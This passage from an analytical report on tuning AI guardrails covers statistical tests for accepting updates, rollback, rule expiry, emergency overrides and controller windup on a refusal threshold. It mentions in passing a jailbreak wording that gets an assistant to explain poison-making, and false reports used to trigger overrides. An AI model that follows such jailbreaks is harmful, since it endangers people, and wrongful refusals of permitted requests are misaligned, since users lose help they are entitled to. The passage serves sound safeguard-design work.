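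For example, if the new model wins on 12 examples and loses on 5, the probability is 7% and the update can pass. If it wins on 10 and loses on 5, the probability is 15% and the update fails, even though accuracy rose by about six points.

The tests included a control stage with more examples of tasks the model already knew, where an update shouldn't help. The rule rejected that update in all three runs with each model, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. It also accepted every useful update to the smaller model. But in all three runs with the larger model, it rejected an update for classifying financial news, because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to confirm with 80 examples. Models trained without the rule reached 69–73% on that task, compared with 66% for the model that kept its old weights.

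More test data would reduce this problem. If an update fixes 10% of answers and spoils 5%, the operator needs about 270 examples for an 80% chance of accepting it. Removing the rule lowered the smaller model's average accuracy by 1.2 points, but the effect varied a lot between runs. Saeed and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage to how it trains the model, and describe the test mainly as a safeguard against useless updates.

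Frequent releases weaken such a test. An operator who tested one candidate every five hours would run about 34 tests a week, and at a 10% error rate would accept about three updates a week even if none of them helped. Small losses can also add up. If each update may score up to five points below the previous version, four updates could lower the score on an older task by 20 points. The operator could prevent this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed earlier version.

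### Rollback and expiry

Rollback restores an earlier setting after a change goes wrong. With θ, this means restoring one number. But if audits take a week, the next seven daily results will still come from the withdrawn setting, and the controller would respond to errors that no longer exist. The program should record which setting produced each result and ignore those from the withdrawn one.

LiSA keeps every broad rule that the language model has proposed and rebuilds the active list from them at each refresh, so a bad rule that an operator deletes only from the active list can return the following night.

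Expiry removes a change after a set period unless someone renews it. This would help with rules that have gone out of date. LiSA's counts don't fade with age, so a rule with 50 supporting reports and no contradictions would need about 28 contradictions to fall below the cut-off. If a company changes its privacy policy, its guardrail could keep applying the old rule until users had reported dozens of mistakes. With a 90-day expiry, the rule would have to gather new support. But useful rules for rare situations would also lapse, such as one about tax forms that matters only in April.

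An expiry date is even more useful for emergency restrictions. It would have forced Meta to decide whether to keep the thresholds it lowered in October 2023 and still hadn't restored in December.

### Emergencies and temporary overrides

All these limits slow the response to an emergency, which is unacceptable when one answer could kill someone. Suppose a wording that gets the assistant to explain how to make a poison starts spreading online. With a maximum step of 0.01 a day, lowering θ from 0.72 to 0.52 would take 20 days. A broad rule in LiSA would have to wait for several reports and the nightly refresh, and a retrained model would need labelled examples and a test.

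The objection is a good reason to prepare a stricter setting that the operator can apply at once, while keeping the ordinary limits on learned changes. Saeed and colleagues' system sets an ordinary threshold and a stricter one before deployment. When an alarm flags unusual inputs or predictions, the system automatically switches to the stricter threshold, and the model answers fewer questions.

In one test, the questions changed to a general knowledge exam, and the target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions. The smaller model exceeded the target in 98% of simulated runs with a fixed threshold and in 44% with the switch. For the larger model, the switch reduced this only from 100% to 84%. On another task, the switch made the smaller model answer fewer questions but exceed the target more often, in 38% of runs instead of 20%. A stricter threshold helps only if the score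 still separates good answers from bad ones.

One of the detectors also gave a false alarm in 6% of runs with the smaller model and 10% with the larger one, above the intended maximum of 5%. If those runs were 400 decisions long, like the others, a service with a million requests a day would have about 150 false alarms a day at the 6% rate. The service would need a much less sensitive detector, which would take longer to flag a real emergency.

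A person can also override the controller. An override with no end date is safest if the danger lasts, but someone has to remember to remove it. One that ends automatically after three days avoids this problem but might end while the danger continues. A renewable override seems better than either, provided that the program warns staff before it ends and someone has to give a reason for each extension. For the most serious harms, an operator might reasonably keep the restriction in place until someone decides whether to extend it, as long as the program keeps alerting people that the decision is overdue.

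Before renewing an override, auditors should check whether people are still sending the dangerous requests. The fact that harmful answers have stopped isn't reason enough to renew, because the override would stop them whether or not the danger had passed. Checking at every renewal also limits the damage from attackers who trigger an override with false reports, since they would have to keep up the deception each time.

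The controller also needs to handle the end of an override correctly. For example, a person might hold θ at 0.52 for ten days, during which wrongful refusals rise to 15%. If the controller keeps updating its sum during the override, the sum grows by 0.05 a day, from 0.72 to 1.22. When automatic control resumes, θ jumps to its cap of 0.80 and stays there for another three weeks; without the cap, the assistant would answer everything.

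Åström and Murray describe a standard solution, in which the sum follows the manual setting during the override. Automatic control then starts from 0.52 and brings θ within 0.02 of its normal value in about eight days. The ordinary limit of 0.01 a day would lengthen this to about 19 days and prolong the wrongful refusals. If auditors have confirmed that the danger is over, restoring both θ and the sum to 0.72 immediately would be better.
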